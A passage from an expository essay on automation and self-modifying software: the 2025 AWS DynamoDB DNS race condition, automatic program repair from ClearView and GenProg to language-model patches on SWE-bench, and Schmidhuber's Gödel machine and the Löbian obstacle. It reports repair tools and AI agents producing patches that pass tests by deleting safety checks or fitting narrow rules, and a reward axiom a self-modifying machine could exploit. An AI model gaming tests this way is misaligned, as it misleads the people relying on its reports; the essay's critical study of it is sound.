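This system could change its configuration but not its code. It controlled which load balancers DynamoDB's addresses led to and how much traffic each received. That puts it in the top two rows of the table of levels, and it would not count as autonomic in the lawyers' sense. Its behaviour was still underdetermined, because neither the goal nor the program determined the order in which the three Enactors got the locks. The designers left the order open on purpose. They expected an Enactor to apply a slightly outdated plan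 occasionally and relied on the next update to correct it.

### How the address became empty

A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on the order in which simultaneous processes happen to reach certain steps. This one involved two of the three Enactors, labeled A and B in the table below. The plan numbers in the table are invented.

| Step | Enactor A | Enactor B | Plan in use at the main address |
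|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picks up plan 110, checks that it is newer than the plan in use, and starts on the list of addresses | Works normally | 109 |
| 2 | Finds locks taken several times in a row, and waits | Applies newer plans | 111 and later |
| 3 | Is still waiting | Applies plan 145 to every address | 145 |
| 4 | Gets the lock and writes plan 110 | Starts to clean up plans much older than 145 | 110 |
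| 5 | Moves on | Deletes plan 110 | None |

Enactor A's check was correct in step 1 but out of date by step 4, and A did not check again. Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, calls this a classic flaw, in which a program tests a condition and acts on the result after the condition has changed. The lock only stopped two Enactors from writing to an address at the same moment, so it did not prevent an Enactor from writing an old plan.

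The main address became empty only because A wrote plan 110 to it after B had updated it and before B deleted that plan. If A had written plan 110 just before B's update, B would have replaced it with plan 145. If A had reached the address after the deletion, it would have skipped plan 110, at least in Demirbas's model of the system, where an Enactor skips a plan that no longer exists.

Plan 110 also had to be old enough for the clean-up to delete it. Suppose the Planner writes r plans an hour and the clean-up deletes plans more than k generations old. A plan is then in danger only if its Enactor is delayed by d hours, where

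r × d > k.

In a hypothetical case where k is 30, the danger begins after half an hour if the Planner writes a plan every minute, and after five hours if it writes one every ten minutes. Howard said that with fewer plans the race would never have been discovered. Most of the plans added capacity or shifted traffic, which didn't have to happen quickly.

The Enactors were constantly installing new plans, so an empty address should have caused only a short outage. However, every update also had to save the current plan as a fallback in case the new one failed. Installing the new plan and saving the old one formed a single transaction, so either both changes took effect or neither did. With plan 110 gone, there was nothing to save. The code could not handle that case, so every update failed and none of the three Enactors could fill the address again.

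### Five sensible precautions

The blog Surfing Complexity (2025) lists five mechanisms that contributed to the failure, all of which AWS had built to improve reliability. Running several Enactors protects against losing one. The lock makes the sequence of changes easier for engineers to reason about. The clean-up keeps Route 53 from filling with old records, the transaction prevents half-finished changes, and the saved copy allows a quick rollback from a bad plan.

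Checking a plan's age only once was also reasonable as long as Enactors finished their lists quickly, which they normally did. Howard's team expected the three Enactors to share any waiting for locks evenly, and one Enactor very rarely lost out several times in a row.

Ordinary testing is poor at finding such faults. Howard said that a test might run a million times without producing the fatal sequence, and that an engineer who saw it fail once might just press "retry". The number of possible sequences grows quickly. If three Enactors each carry out six steps, the 18 steps can occur in about 17 million orders (18!/(6!)³).

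A model checker works better, because it checks every order of events that its model of the system allows. Younas (2025) modelled the race for such a checker ten days after the outage, and Demirbas built on that model. Demirbas's model has one Planner and two Enactors, and it forbids deleting the plan in use. No race could appear while each Enactor received a plan, applied it and cleaned up in one uninterrupted step. When he split this into three steps, so that the other Enactor could act in between, the checker found a sequence much like the one in the table. Demirbas explains the split as a trade-off made for speed, because an Enactor that did everything in one step would hold up the others.

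AWS uses formal models for other parts of DynamoDB but had none for this part. When its engineers built one after the outage, they found that the original design was correct. Small changes to the code over the years had introduced the race, so the design would have passed a check before launch. ActivFORMS avoids this particular problem because it has no separate code that could come to differ from the checked diagrams.

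AWS's engineers instead used an AI assistant, Amazon Q, to compare the code in production with the new model. Some of the differences it found were deliberate simplifications in the model, and others had led to the race. Howard warned that people still had to judge the results. When the engineers had Amazon Q search the logs for the start of the trouble, it picked out a failure that the outage had caused, more than a minute after the address became empty.

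### The night and the following day

AWS's summary and Howard's talk give the following times, all in Pacific time.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m., 19 October | DynamoDB's main address becomes empty and new connections fail |
| 12:38 a.m., 20 October | Engineers identify the DNS records as the source |
| 1:15 a.m. | A temporary fix reconnects some of AWS's internal services |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the public address, and customers reconnect over the next 15 minutes. New virtual servers still fail to start |
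| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers restrict requests and restart some of the programs that manage physical servers |
| 5:28 a.m. | Some new virtual servers start again, but their network settings arrive late |
| 5:30 a.m. | Customers' load balancers begin to drop connections |
| 5:38 a.m. | Engineers finish switching off the DNS automation in every region |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers, which ends the connection errors |
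| 1:50 p.m. | Virtual servers start normally again and the last restrictions on requests end |
| 2:20 p.m. | The last of the main services recovers |

Some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, had to wait until 4:05 the next morning.

Finding the cause took 50 minutes, partly because the team first worked on a smaller network fault that happened to begin seconds before DynamoDB failed. AWS's automatic diagnosis had reported that the two coincided, and a network fault can easily bring down a database. The team kept working on the network until 12:26, when someone pointed out in the incident chat that the network fault could not explain everything. This account comes from an interview with Gavin McCullagh, an Amazon engineer who worked on the outage throughout, in *How AWS deals with a major outage* (Gergely, 2025).

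Hundreds of alarms went off for the responsible team alone. One pointed directly to the cause, but the engineers needed 15 minutes to find it. DNS reported no error and answered each query with an empty list of addresses. The records had long machine-generated identifiers, which tired engineers found hard to tell apart.

The engineers then had to repair the records by hand. AWS had practised for cases in which updates stopped, but many of its tools relied on a working Enactor. McCullagh calls this the "automation paradox": the automation had been so reliable that the team had never had to overwrite these records themselves. The engineers first forced the correct addresses into AWS's internal network. For the public address, they stopped the automation so that it could not interfere, deleted the broken top-level record and created a new one that pointed to an older set of records. They could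 do this because AWS kept old sets, even though the code for saving a copy had blocked the automatic repair.

### Managers that prolonged the outage

The outage continued after DynamoDB was restored, because other managers had reacted to its absence. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, has managers that check each physical machine every few minutes and renew a lease on it. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases kept expiring for more than two and a half hours. Virtual servers already running kept working, but EC2 does not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

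When DynamoDB came back, the managers tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. The attempts took so long that they expired before finishing, and the managers queued them again. Suppose a manager can complete 1,000 renewals a minute and an attempt expires after five minutes. If it works on 20,000 at once, each takes 20 minutes, so they all expire. In batches of 1,000, it could finish them all in 20 minutes. AWS had no written procedure for this. After trying several other remedies, the engineers restricted incoming work and restarted selected managers, which cleared the queues.

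Another manager, which sends new virtual servers their network settings, now had a backlog too. Meanwhile, the system that checks the health of the load balancers was bringing new servers into service before those settings had arrived. Checks on working machines alternately failed and passed, so the system kept removing the machines from DNS and restoring them. This overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays triggered automatic failover, which took whole groups of data centres out of use for some load balancers. In some cases the remaining machines could not handle the traffic.

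It is normally right to treat an unresponsive machine as broken, but here the machines were unresponsive because of another manager's backlog. Kephart and Chess had warned about this kind of problem, in which elements keep changing one another's conditions. The health checker could not detect the backlog, and the more machines it removed, the worse the shortage became. The engineers stopped the cycle by switching off the failover and turned it back on at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered.

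### What AWS changed

All regions ran the same software, so the race could have occurred in any of them. AWS therefore switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide on the first morning, before anyone knew the exact sequence of events. The existing records stayed in place and customers could still connect. According to Howard, engineers had fixed the race and validated the fix by 22 October. They installed it in a first region by 24 October and had the automation running again everywhere by 28 October.

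AWS also promised extra protection against incorrect plans, a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail, new tests of EC2's recovery procedure, and restrictions on incoming work based on queue length. A longer project will divide DynamoDB into cells, separate copies that each serve some customers. Each cell will have its own DNS name and DNS management, so one bad update cannot disconnect a whole region.

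Howard's team is also considering two speeds for updates. Everyday changes could take hours, with careful checks along the way, and only emergencies would go through at once. But nobody can be sure a rarely used emergency route will work when it is needed. Manual repair had the same problem, and was slow because nobody had ever done it.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025) argues more broadly that automation removes common failures but adds rarer ones that can be much more severe, and that the new limit on load balancers is itself more automation. The post does not object to the limit, but it argues that AWS should also prepare for unforeseen failures by giving engineers more manual controls and the experience to know when to use them. The switch that turned off automatic failover was one such control, and overwriting the DNS records should have been another.

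### Was automation the mistake?

Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* (2025) concluded that automation caused the outage and made it harder to recover from. Both statements are true, but they do not mean AWS should have managed the records by hand. At one record a minute, a person would need 3,333 hours, or 83 forty-hour weeks, to update 200,000 records once, and many of the load balancers would have changed long before then.

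People have caused AWS outages too. According to BYU's *Amazon ELB Service Event in the US-East Region*, an engineer accidentally ran a maintenance process on AWS's live load-balancer system on Christmas Eve 2012 and deleted data that the system needed. In AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), an employee following an established procedure mistyped one input and removed more servers than intended, and the S3 storage service took over four hours to recover fully. AWS then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and never reduce them below a minimum. The limit it announced for load balancers in 2025 is similar, although that time a program had removed the machines.

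The speed and reach of the automation are easier to criticise. For at least four days after the outage, AWS ran DynamoDB everywhere with the DNS automation off. Howard said this was acceptable because AWS plans new capacity weeks or months ahead. If the records could stay unchanged for that long, most updates could probably have been made more slowly and to one part of a region at a time. AWS still needs to be able to make fast updates, because it sometimes has to move traffic away from a failing group of data centres immediately, although no such emergency arose in those few days.

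Deciding between automatic and manual control would require comparing the expected harm from each, which is the number of changes times the chance that a change causes an outage times the average damage per outage. Public records do not include these figures. AWS lists 18 major events since 2011, but the list omits the millions of changes that went well and the failures that automation prevented.

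The chance of an outage is also hard to estimate because outages are rare. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes a consultant who put AWS's availability at 99.84 per cent over one year and 99.95 per cent over five. The missing 0.16 per cent of a year is 14 hours, so this outage accounts for practically all of it. AWS built the Enactors about three years before they failed. If such failures occur independently and at a steady rate, one failure in three years is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate anywhere from less than one a century to almost two a year.

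Near misses would provide evidence sooner. AWS could count how often an Enactor is about to write a plan old enough for the clean-up to delete, and compare the counts in cells that update quickly with those in cells that update slowly. To test manual control in a similar way, AWS could have engineers regularly rewrite a small set of records by hand and count their mistakes. This would also give the engineers practice for the next time the automation fails.

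## Automatic program repair: wrong patches that pass every test

In the accounting system that Kephart and Chess imagined, software traced the wrong output to one module, but a human developer wrote the fix. In automatic program repair, software writes the fix too. A repair program writes a patch, which is a change to another program's code. This kind of change belongs in the third row of the table of levels. The repair program usually accepts the patch if the changed program passes a set of tests. Researchers built such systems for several years before anyone checked systematically how often patches that passed were still wrong.

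### ClearView: repairing a program while it runs

*Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) presented ClearView, a system that could repair Windows programs without their source code and without restarting them. ClearView first observes normal runs. It records the values that the program handles at each instruction and looks for invariants, statements that were true every time, such as "this length is at least 1" or "this call always leads to one of these three functions". Monitors also check for two signs of an attack: a write outside the memory reserved for it, and a jump to code that the program should never run. When a monitor detects either, it shuts the program down, which stops the attack but leaves the user without a running program.

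ClearView then installs small patches that only check the invariants near the point of failure. The next two times the attack arrives, it records which invariants were broken just before the failure. For each of these it writes patches that force the invariant to hold, by changing a value, calling a function seen during normal runs, skipping the call or returning early. It tries the patches one at a time in the running program. A patch counts as successful if the program then runs for ten seconds without a crash or an alarm, and its score is

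(s − f) + b,

where s is the number of successes, f the number of failures, and b a bonus that the patch loses the first time it fails. ClearView always uses the patch with the highest score and goes on scoring it, so it can still remove the patch much later.

In one attack, a web page made the Firefox browser calculate a negative length for a piece of text. The routine that copies text treats a negative number as a huge positive one, so it copied the attacker's data over other parts of memory. ClearView had learned that this length was always at least 1. Its patch set the length to 1, and Firefox kept running.

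This attack was part of a February 2008 trial funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Eleven engineers from the security company Sparta attacked Firefox in ten ways. They had ClearView's source code and its developers' notes on its weaknesses. ClearView blocked all ten attacks and found working patches for seven, on average 4.9 minutes after the first attack. Developers at the time needed 28 days on average to write and distribute such a fix. After the trial, a configuration change and a larger set of training pages produced patches for two more. The last attack broke a rule about the sum of several lengths, which ClearView could not express.

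The attackers could not find a legitimate web page that the patched browser displayed wrongly. But the conditions favoured ClearView, because its developers had trained it on twelve pages chosen to exercise the parts of Firefox with known weaknesses. ClearView also slowed the browser, and pages took three times as long to load with every monitor on.

ClearView scores a patch by counting crashes and alarms, without checking whether the output is right. A patch that cuts a text to one character scores as well as a perfect one, though the result is rarely what the page's author intended. Perkins and colleagues considered this acceptable for programs that have to stay available and can tolerate some variation in their results, but less suitable for a compiler, which has to translate every detail of the source code correctly.

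### GenProg's search

Researchers at the universities of Virginia and New Mexico developed GenProg at about the same time. It works on source code and aims to fix a fault permanently. It needs the faulty program, some tests that the program passes and at least one that it fails. The paper *GenProg*, by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, gives the example of a small web server that crashes when a request states a negative length for its contents. The failing test sends such a request. A server that ignored every request would pass that test, so another test fetches an ordinary page and checks the result.

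GenProg first weights each statement in the program by which tests run it. In the version that Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues tested on a large scale in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, a statement gets a weight of 1 if only failing tests run it, 0.1 if passing tests run it too, and 0 if no test runs it. GenProg then makes a population of random patches. For each, it picks a statement according to these weights and either deletes it, replaces it with a statement from elsewhere in the program, or inserts one from elsewhere in the program before it. It never writes a new statement, on the theory that a program with a mistake in one place often does the same thing correctly somewhere else.

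Next, GenProg runs the tests on each patched program and scores the patch by the number of tests passed, counting the originally failing ones double. To save time, it uses only a sample of the originally passing tests at this stage. Patches with high scores become parents. GenProg joins the edits of two parents into one list, keeps each edit with a probability of one half, and mutates the result again. It repeats this cycle until a patch passes every test or time runs out. For the web server, the search eventually copied in a length check from another part of the program.

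Le Goues and colleagues collected 105 faults from eight open-source programs with 5.1 million lines of code and over 10,000 tests. They reported that GenProg repaired 55 of the faults, taking an average of 96 minutes and $7.32 of rented computing time per repair.

### The 2015 re-examination

Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues downloaded GenProg's patches, applied them and reran the tests for *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). They called a patch plausible if it gave the right output for every test, and correct if it removed the fault. Of the 414 patches reported for the 55 faults, only 110 were plausible, and these covered 18 faults.

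The other 304 had passed because of errors in the testing software. For libtiff, an image-processing library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, so a patch could pass even if it ruined the image. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP and ran on the patched version. A patch that made PHP crash could therefore count as a success.

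Qi and colleagues examined the 110 plausible patches by hand. Five were correct, and they repaired two of the 105 faults. 104 of the patches had the same effect as a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or leaving a function early. In a typical case, a safety check rejected some valid input. The tests included that input but none that the check should reject, so a patch could pass by removing the check. One such patch in libtiff reopened an old security hole that could let a remote attacker run their own code.

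Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to see how much GenProg's search contributed. Kali deletes statements, inserts early returns, or makes a condition always true or always false. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 faults and correct ones for three, slightly more than GenProg in both cases.

Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. When Qi and colleagues repaired the testing software and added tests that exposed the wrong patches, GenProg found 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests that exposed those too, it found none. One likely reason is that most of the faults had only one failing test. If a program passes 99 of 100 tests, a patch can score higher only by passing all 100, so the scores don't show whether the search is getting closer. Another likely reason is that the correct patch often needs a statement that doesn't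 exist anywhere in the program.

One of the four, Martin Rinard, had helped build ClearView and was working on newer repair tools, so he was not a neutral judge. But readers don't have to rely on his judgement, because the team produced a test that exposes the fault in each wrong GenProg patch. The team also judged ClearView by the same standard and counted at least four of its nine successful patches as correct.

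### Three patches for one discount

An invented example shows why passing the tests is weak evidence that a patch is correct. A shop takes 10 euros off every order of 100 euros or more, but the programmer wrote "more than 100" by mistake, so an order of exactly 100 euros gets no discount. The program has two tests. It passes the first, that an order of 50 euros costs 50, but fails the second, that an order of 100 euros costs 90. Patches A, B and C each change the discount condition, and all three pass both tests.

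| Condition for the discount | Order of 50 | Order of 100 | Order of 99 | Order of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the shop wants | 50 | 90 | 99 | 190 |
| Faulty program: more than 100 | 50 | **100** | 99 | 190 |
| Patch A: 100 or more | 50 | 90 | 99 | 190 |
| Patch B: more than 50 | 50 | 90 | **89** | 190 |
| Patch C: exactly 100 | 50 | 90 | 99 | **200** |

Only patch A is right. If a third test used an order of 99, B would fail and C would pass. If it used an order of 200, C would fail and B would pass. Without the test for 50, a patch that deleted the condition and gave everyone the discount would also pass. GenProg mostly found patches of this kind.

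Suppose orders are whole numbers of euros from 0 to 999, and a program can grant or refuse the discount for each amount separately, so there are 2^1000 possible programs. Two tests fix the decision for two amounts and leave 2^998 programs. A third test leaves 2^997, only one of which is correct. The tests therefore underdetermine the program, and adding a few more hardly helps.

A programmer would object that nobody writes a discount like that. If the discount must start at some amount and apply to everything above it, the first two tests leave only 50 possible starting points, from 51 to 100, and a third test with an order of 99 leaves exactly one. So three tests can be enough if the form of the discount is already known. Human programmers have that knowledge, but GenProg had only the tests and the existing code.

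The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a set of tests lets through one wrong patch in 1,000. If half of a developer's patches are right, about 1,000 right patches would pass for every wrong one. If only one candidate in 10,000 from a random search is right, about ten wrong patches would pass for every right one. A patch that passes is therefore almost certainly right if the developer wrote it, but probably wrong if the search found it. The gap is smaller in practice because a developer's mistakes are subtler than random ones, so more of them pass the tests.

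### Patches from language models

Language models have better odds of writing a correct patch because they can read a description of the problem and have learned from a great deal of human code. They are usually tested on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problem reports from 12 Python projects. It counts a problem as solved if the patch passes tests that developers wrote for the original human fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people screened for quality. Some agents use their SWE-bench scores to select new versions of themselves.

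In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied patches from three repair tools that had passed the benchmark's tests. The benchmark ran only the test files that had changed along with the human fix. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8 per cent of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to expose differences in behaviour between each patch and the human fix, and found differences for 29.6 per cent. A patch that behaves differently may still be acceptable, so they examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong. From this they estimated that about 11 per cent of all passing patches were wrong.

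One of their examples closely resembles the deleted safety checks of 2015. In a certain mode, the mathematics library SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates when asked to create the point (1, 2), though both numbers are real. The human fix corrected the check, while the tool's patch turned it off in that mode, so SymPy created the point but would also accept coordinates that really were imaginary.

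Stronger tests catch more wrong patches. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write additional tests for the lines that each human fix affected. The models also wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents, or about one in five. The top agent dropped to fifth place, with its score falling from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent.

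In one of these tasks, Django, a framework for building websites, had to send a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", so 25 patches passed without converting the password to text. They would fail for someone who entered the password as a number. The new tests are sometimes too strict, so some of the rejected patches may be acceptable, and some wrong patches may have passed even the stronger tests.

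The two studies used different agents and different tests, so the increase from 11 per cent to 20 does not mean that the models got worse. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises an earlier manual check, which found that 12.75 per cent of 251 patches from a GPT-4 agent were wrong but passed the tests. All these figures are far better than GenProg's, where 105 of the 110 plausible patches were wrong, although GenProg was repairing faults in other programs.

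Tests also catch most bad patches. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) examined wrong repairs by language models and found that patches that passed every developer-written test made up 16.38 per cent of the errors, so the tests had caught about five in six. Some of these patches contained a narrow rule to fit the failing case, much like patch C.

A test can also reject a correct patch. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests that required details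 the task never mentioned, and others had tests that checked too little. The best models passed 80.3 per cent of the benchmark's tasks. If 30 per cent are broken, at least a tenth of all the tasks must be both broken and passed, and a pass on one of those is weak evidence that the model solved the problem.

### Where a person decides

Two large companies that built repair systems had a person review patches that passed the tests before they went live. Facebook's SapFix, announced in 2018, worked on crashes that an automatic testing tool, Sapienz, had found in the company's apps. SapFix could undo the change that had caused the crash, apply a template based on engineers' earlier fixes, or try small edits, much as GenProg did. It tested the candidate patches and sent the promising ones to an engineer, who decided whether to use them.

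In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an agent that repairs security flaws and had already contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects. It checks its patches with several kinds of program analysis, and a second language model compares the code before and after the change. Human researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project, whose maintainers could still refuse it.

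Le Goues and colleagues had a similar use in mind for GenProg. They compared it to bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for fixes. Tarsnap, an online backup service, received about 200 bounty submissions over four months, and its developers checked all of them by hand.

A reviewer who knows the shop's policy can recognise patch B at a glance, but real patches take more work. To judge the SymPy patch, Wang and colleagues had to read the definitions of two other functions. A test that tries to create an imaginary point shows the mistake immediately, but they could generate it only because they had the human fix to compare with, and a new fault has no such fix.

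A repair system could instead compare several plausible patches with one another. In the discount example, A and B give different prices for orders from 51 to 99, and A and C for orders above 100. The reviewer would only have to say what orders of 99 and 200 should cost, which takes less time than reading three patches and requires no programming. This works only if the patches contain different mistakes. On the Django task, 25 patches lacked the same conversion, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed the omission.

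### Human patches are often wrong too

A defender of automatic repair can reply that people also write bad patches. The race condition in AWS's DNS system came from small code changes over several years, which had presumably passed their tests. People also delete functionality. One attack on Firefox exploited a fault in the code for an extension of the GIF image format. The developers fixed it by removing support for the extension, while ClearView's patch, once its configuration allowed it, stopped the attack and still let Firefox display the image correctly.

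METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a rare direct comparison of test results with maintainers' judgements. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by language models and 47 by people, without telling them which was which. The projects had accepted all 47 human patches years before, but the maintainers now accepted only about 68 per cent of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the models' patches that passed the tests.

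A refusal doesn't always mean that a patch is wrong. Some of the models' patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but the maintainers refused others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The tested models also had only one attempt, whereas the human patches had already been reviewed and revised. METR therefore warns against treating the result as a direct comparison between people and AI. A fairer test would give both the same faults to fix and the same chance to respond to a reviewer, and would measure how long each takes to produce a patch that the maintainers accept.

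Even with equal error rates, the consequences could differ, because an automatic system can install its patches much faster and more widely. ClearView could send a patch within minutes to every computer in a group, including those that had never met the attack. This speed is valuable during an attack, but a patch with a subtle fault would spread just as quickly, and ClearView would withdraw it only if it caused a crash or an alarm.

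## The Gödel machine: changing code only after a proof that the change helps

A repair program like GenProg accepts a patch that passes some tests, so it can accept wrong patches. In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) set a much stricter condition for a program that rewrites itself. It may change its code only after it has proved mathematically that the change is worth making. Schmidhuber named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

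### A program that contains its own description

The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. The problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The proof searcher looks for a better program to replace the problem solver, itself or both. The goal is a utility function, usually the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life:

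u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the last time step, and E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Searching for proofs takes time that the machine could use to earn rewards, and u accounts for this lost time.

The proof searcher needs axioms, which are statements it may use without proof. They describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory, which events bring a reward, what is known about the surroundings, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and the utility function. They also include the full text of the initial program, which itself contains the axioms. Programmers have long known how to handle this kind of circularity, for example in programs that print their own text.

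The searcher builds a proof line by line. Each line is an axiom, follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic, or records something the machine has just read in its own memory. No instruction can add any other kind of line, so a finished proof needs no separate check. When the last line has the required form, the machine runs a replacement program, which may overwrite everything except a few parts reserved by the hardware, such as the clock.

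The machine can therefore change both its code and the way it changes that code, which is the last row in the table of levels. It can speed up the proof searcher or add new axioms derived from the old ones. It can even delete the searcher if repeating one simple action forever brings the most reward.

### The theorem it has to prove

Before it makes a change, the machine must prove that

u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁).

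If it does not switch, the old program keeps running and searching. The right-hand side therefore includes the value of any better replacement that the search would find later.

Suppose a machine will run for 1,000 hours and earns one point an hour. It finds rewrite A, which would earn 1.2 points an hour but delete the proof searcher. If it kept searching for 500 hours, it would find rewrite B, which earns 1.5 points an hour. Switching to A now gives 1,200 points. Waiting for B gives 500 + 750 = 1,250, so the theorem is false for A and the machine does not switch. If B were 700 hours away, waiting would give only 700 + 450 = 1,150, and switching to A would be better. If A kept the searcher, the machine could switch to A now and to B after 500 hours, for a total of 600 + 750 = 1,350.

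A greedy program would take A in all three cases, because A is an immediate improvement. Schmidhuber calls the machine's rewrites "globally optimal" because they have to beat every alternative the search might still produce. But "globally optimal" here means only that switching is better than waiting for this searcher to find something else, given its axioms and the time left. A far better program may exist that the searcher would never find. The result also assumes that the axioms do not contradict one another.

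A real machine could not predict what it would find in 500 hours, but it doesn't have to calculate either side of the inequality if it can prove which is larger. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to make. He also expects small changes to be easier to justify than complete rewrites. If an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8.30, it should be able to prove, without planning the whole route, that it must leave now.

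The first proof may still take a very long time to find. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries out programs that write proofs and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If the programming language has ten instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of 1 in 10²⁰. Even if that program needs only 20 steps to write its proof, a computer that performs a billion steps a second could take tens of thousands of years to finish it. Schmidhuber hoped that the machine would soon improve its searcher, but the slow initial searcher has to find the first improvement. Designers can start with a different searcher, since the optimality result holds for any searcher. For example, a language model could suggest the proofs, and the rules of logic would still exclude invalid ones.

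### Rice's theorem

Whether a rewrite helps depends on what the new program does, and no general test can determine that. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, covers any property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack. It states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

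The proof builds on an earlier result by Alan Turing, that no procedure can decide for every program and input whether the program ever finishes. Suppose someone had a perfect test for the property "charges 90 euros for an order of 100". A program that runs for ever without answering lacks this property. Let G be a program that has it. To find out whether some other program M ever finishes on an input w, write a new program N that does two things:

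1. Run M on w and ignore the result.
2. Then do whatever G does.

If M finishes, N goes on to behave like G and has the property. If M never finishes, N never reaches the second step, so it lacks the property. A perfect test applied to N would therefore determine whether M finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program, so the perfect test cannot exist. The same argument works for any other property of behaviour, except that G must lack the property if the endless program has it.

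Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, and a Gödel machine needs a proof only for the rewrite it is about to make. It ignores any rewrite that it cannot prove useful. Schmidhuber adds that the theorem is about programs with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life encounters a limited number of events. In principle, one could check every case, though there may be far too many.

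### Useful changes without a proof

A Gödel machine therefore makes the opposite mistake from GenProg. With true axioms, it would make only changes that raise its expected utility, but it would miss many good ones. Gödel showed that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic, those axioms leave some true statements unprovable. Other statements have proofs too long to find within the machine's lifetime.

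Many improvements to ordinary software also depend on facts that are not in the axioms. Keeping copies of popular pages in memory speeds up a website because visitors tend to request the same pages, which engineers know from measurements. An axiom could state how likely repeat requests are, but somebody would have to supply the probability or a way to learn it.

Schmidhuber replies that if a change has no proof, "humans cannot do much either". This reply is unconvincing, because engineers regularly install changes they cannot prove useful and remove the ones that fail. His earlier success-story algorithm worked similarly. It measured whether a learner had been collecting reward faster since each self-modification and undid the modifications that had not helped. He considered it much less powerful in theory than the Gödel machine, but it had solved a complex task.

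### When the axioms are wrong

A valid proof can still lead to a bad change if the axioms describe the world wrongly. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an axiom adds 3 points to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. If a loose cable can also set both bits to 1, a rewrite that keeps the cable loose may provably increase the machine's utility. ActivFORMS had a similar problem, because more simulation runs could not correct an error in its model of the network.

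Contradictory axioms would be worse, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the machine could prove that any replacement was an improvement. A hardware fault could introduce a contradiction. Suppose the axioms imply that a certain memory bit is 0, but a fault has changed it to 1. If the machine reads the bit and records its value in the proof, the proof then contains both claims. Schmidhuber accepts that real hardware makes errors and suggests using probabilities instead of certainties, which avoids some contradictions. Engineers would then have to estimate how likely each kind of fault is.

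The machine may replace all of its initial code, so a reviewer who reads that code would also have to check that the axioms are true and consistent and that the utility function expresses what the owners want. These checks would still not settle how the machine behaves, because several rewrites may satisfy the theorem and the machine makes whichever one it proves useful first.

### The Löbian obstacle

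When a Gödel machine replaces its proof searcher, the new searcher controls all later changes. The old one may therefore need to prove that anything the new one proves is true. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a basic difficulty with this, which they called the Löbian obstacle after the logician Martin Löb.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action serves its goal. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The agent cannot work out everything that the successor will do, because then it would hardly need the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls reasoning about such future versions "Vingean reflection". The agent knows only that the successor will have a proof for each action. To conclude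 that the actions really will serve the goal, it needs the principle

if T proves φ, then φ is true

for every statement φ of the form "this action serves the goal". In this field, a system that can prove the principle for a statement is said to "trust" itself about that statement. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that T can trust itself about φ only if T can already prove φ. According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a proof system therefore cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

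The proof uses a self-referring sentence of the kind Gödel invented. Assume that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then φ".

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T can also prove that it proves L, because checking a proof is mechanical. Combining this with L gives a proof of φ. So if T proves L, T proves φ.
2. Because T trusts itself about φ, it follows that if T proves L, φ is true.
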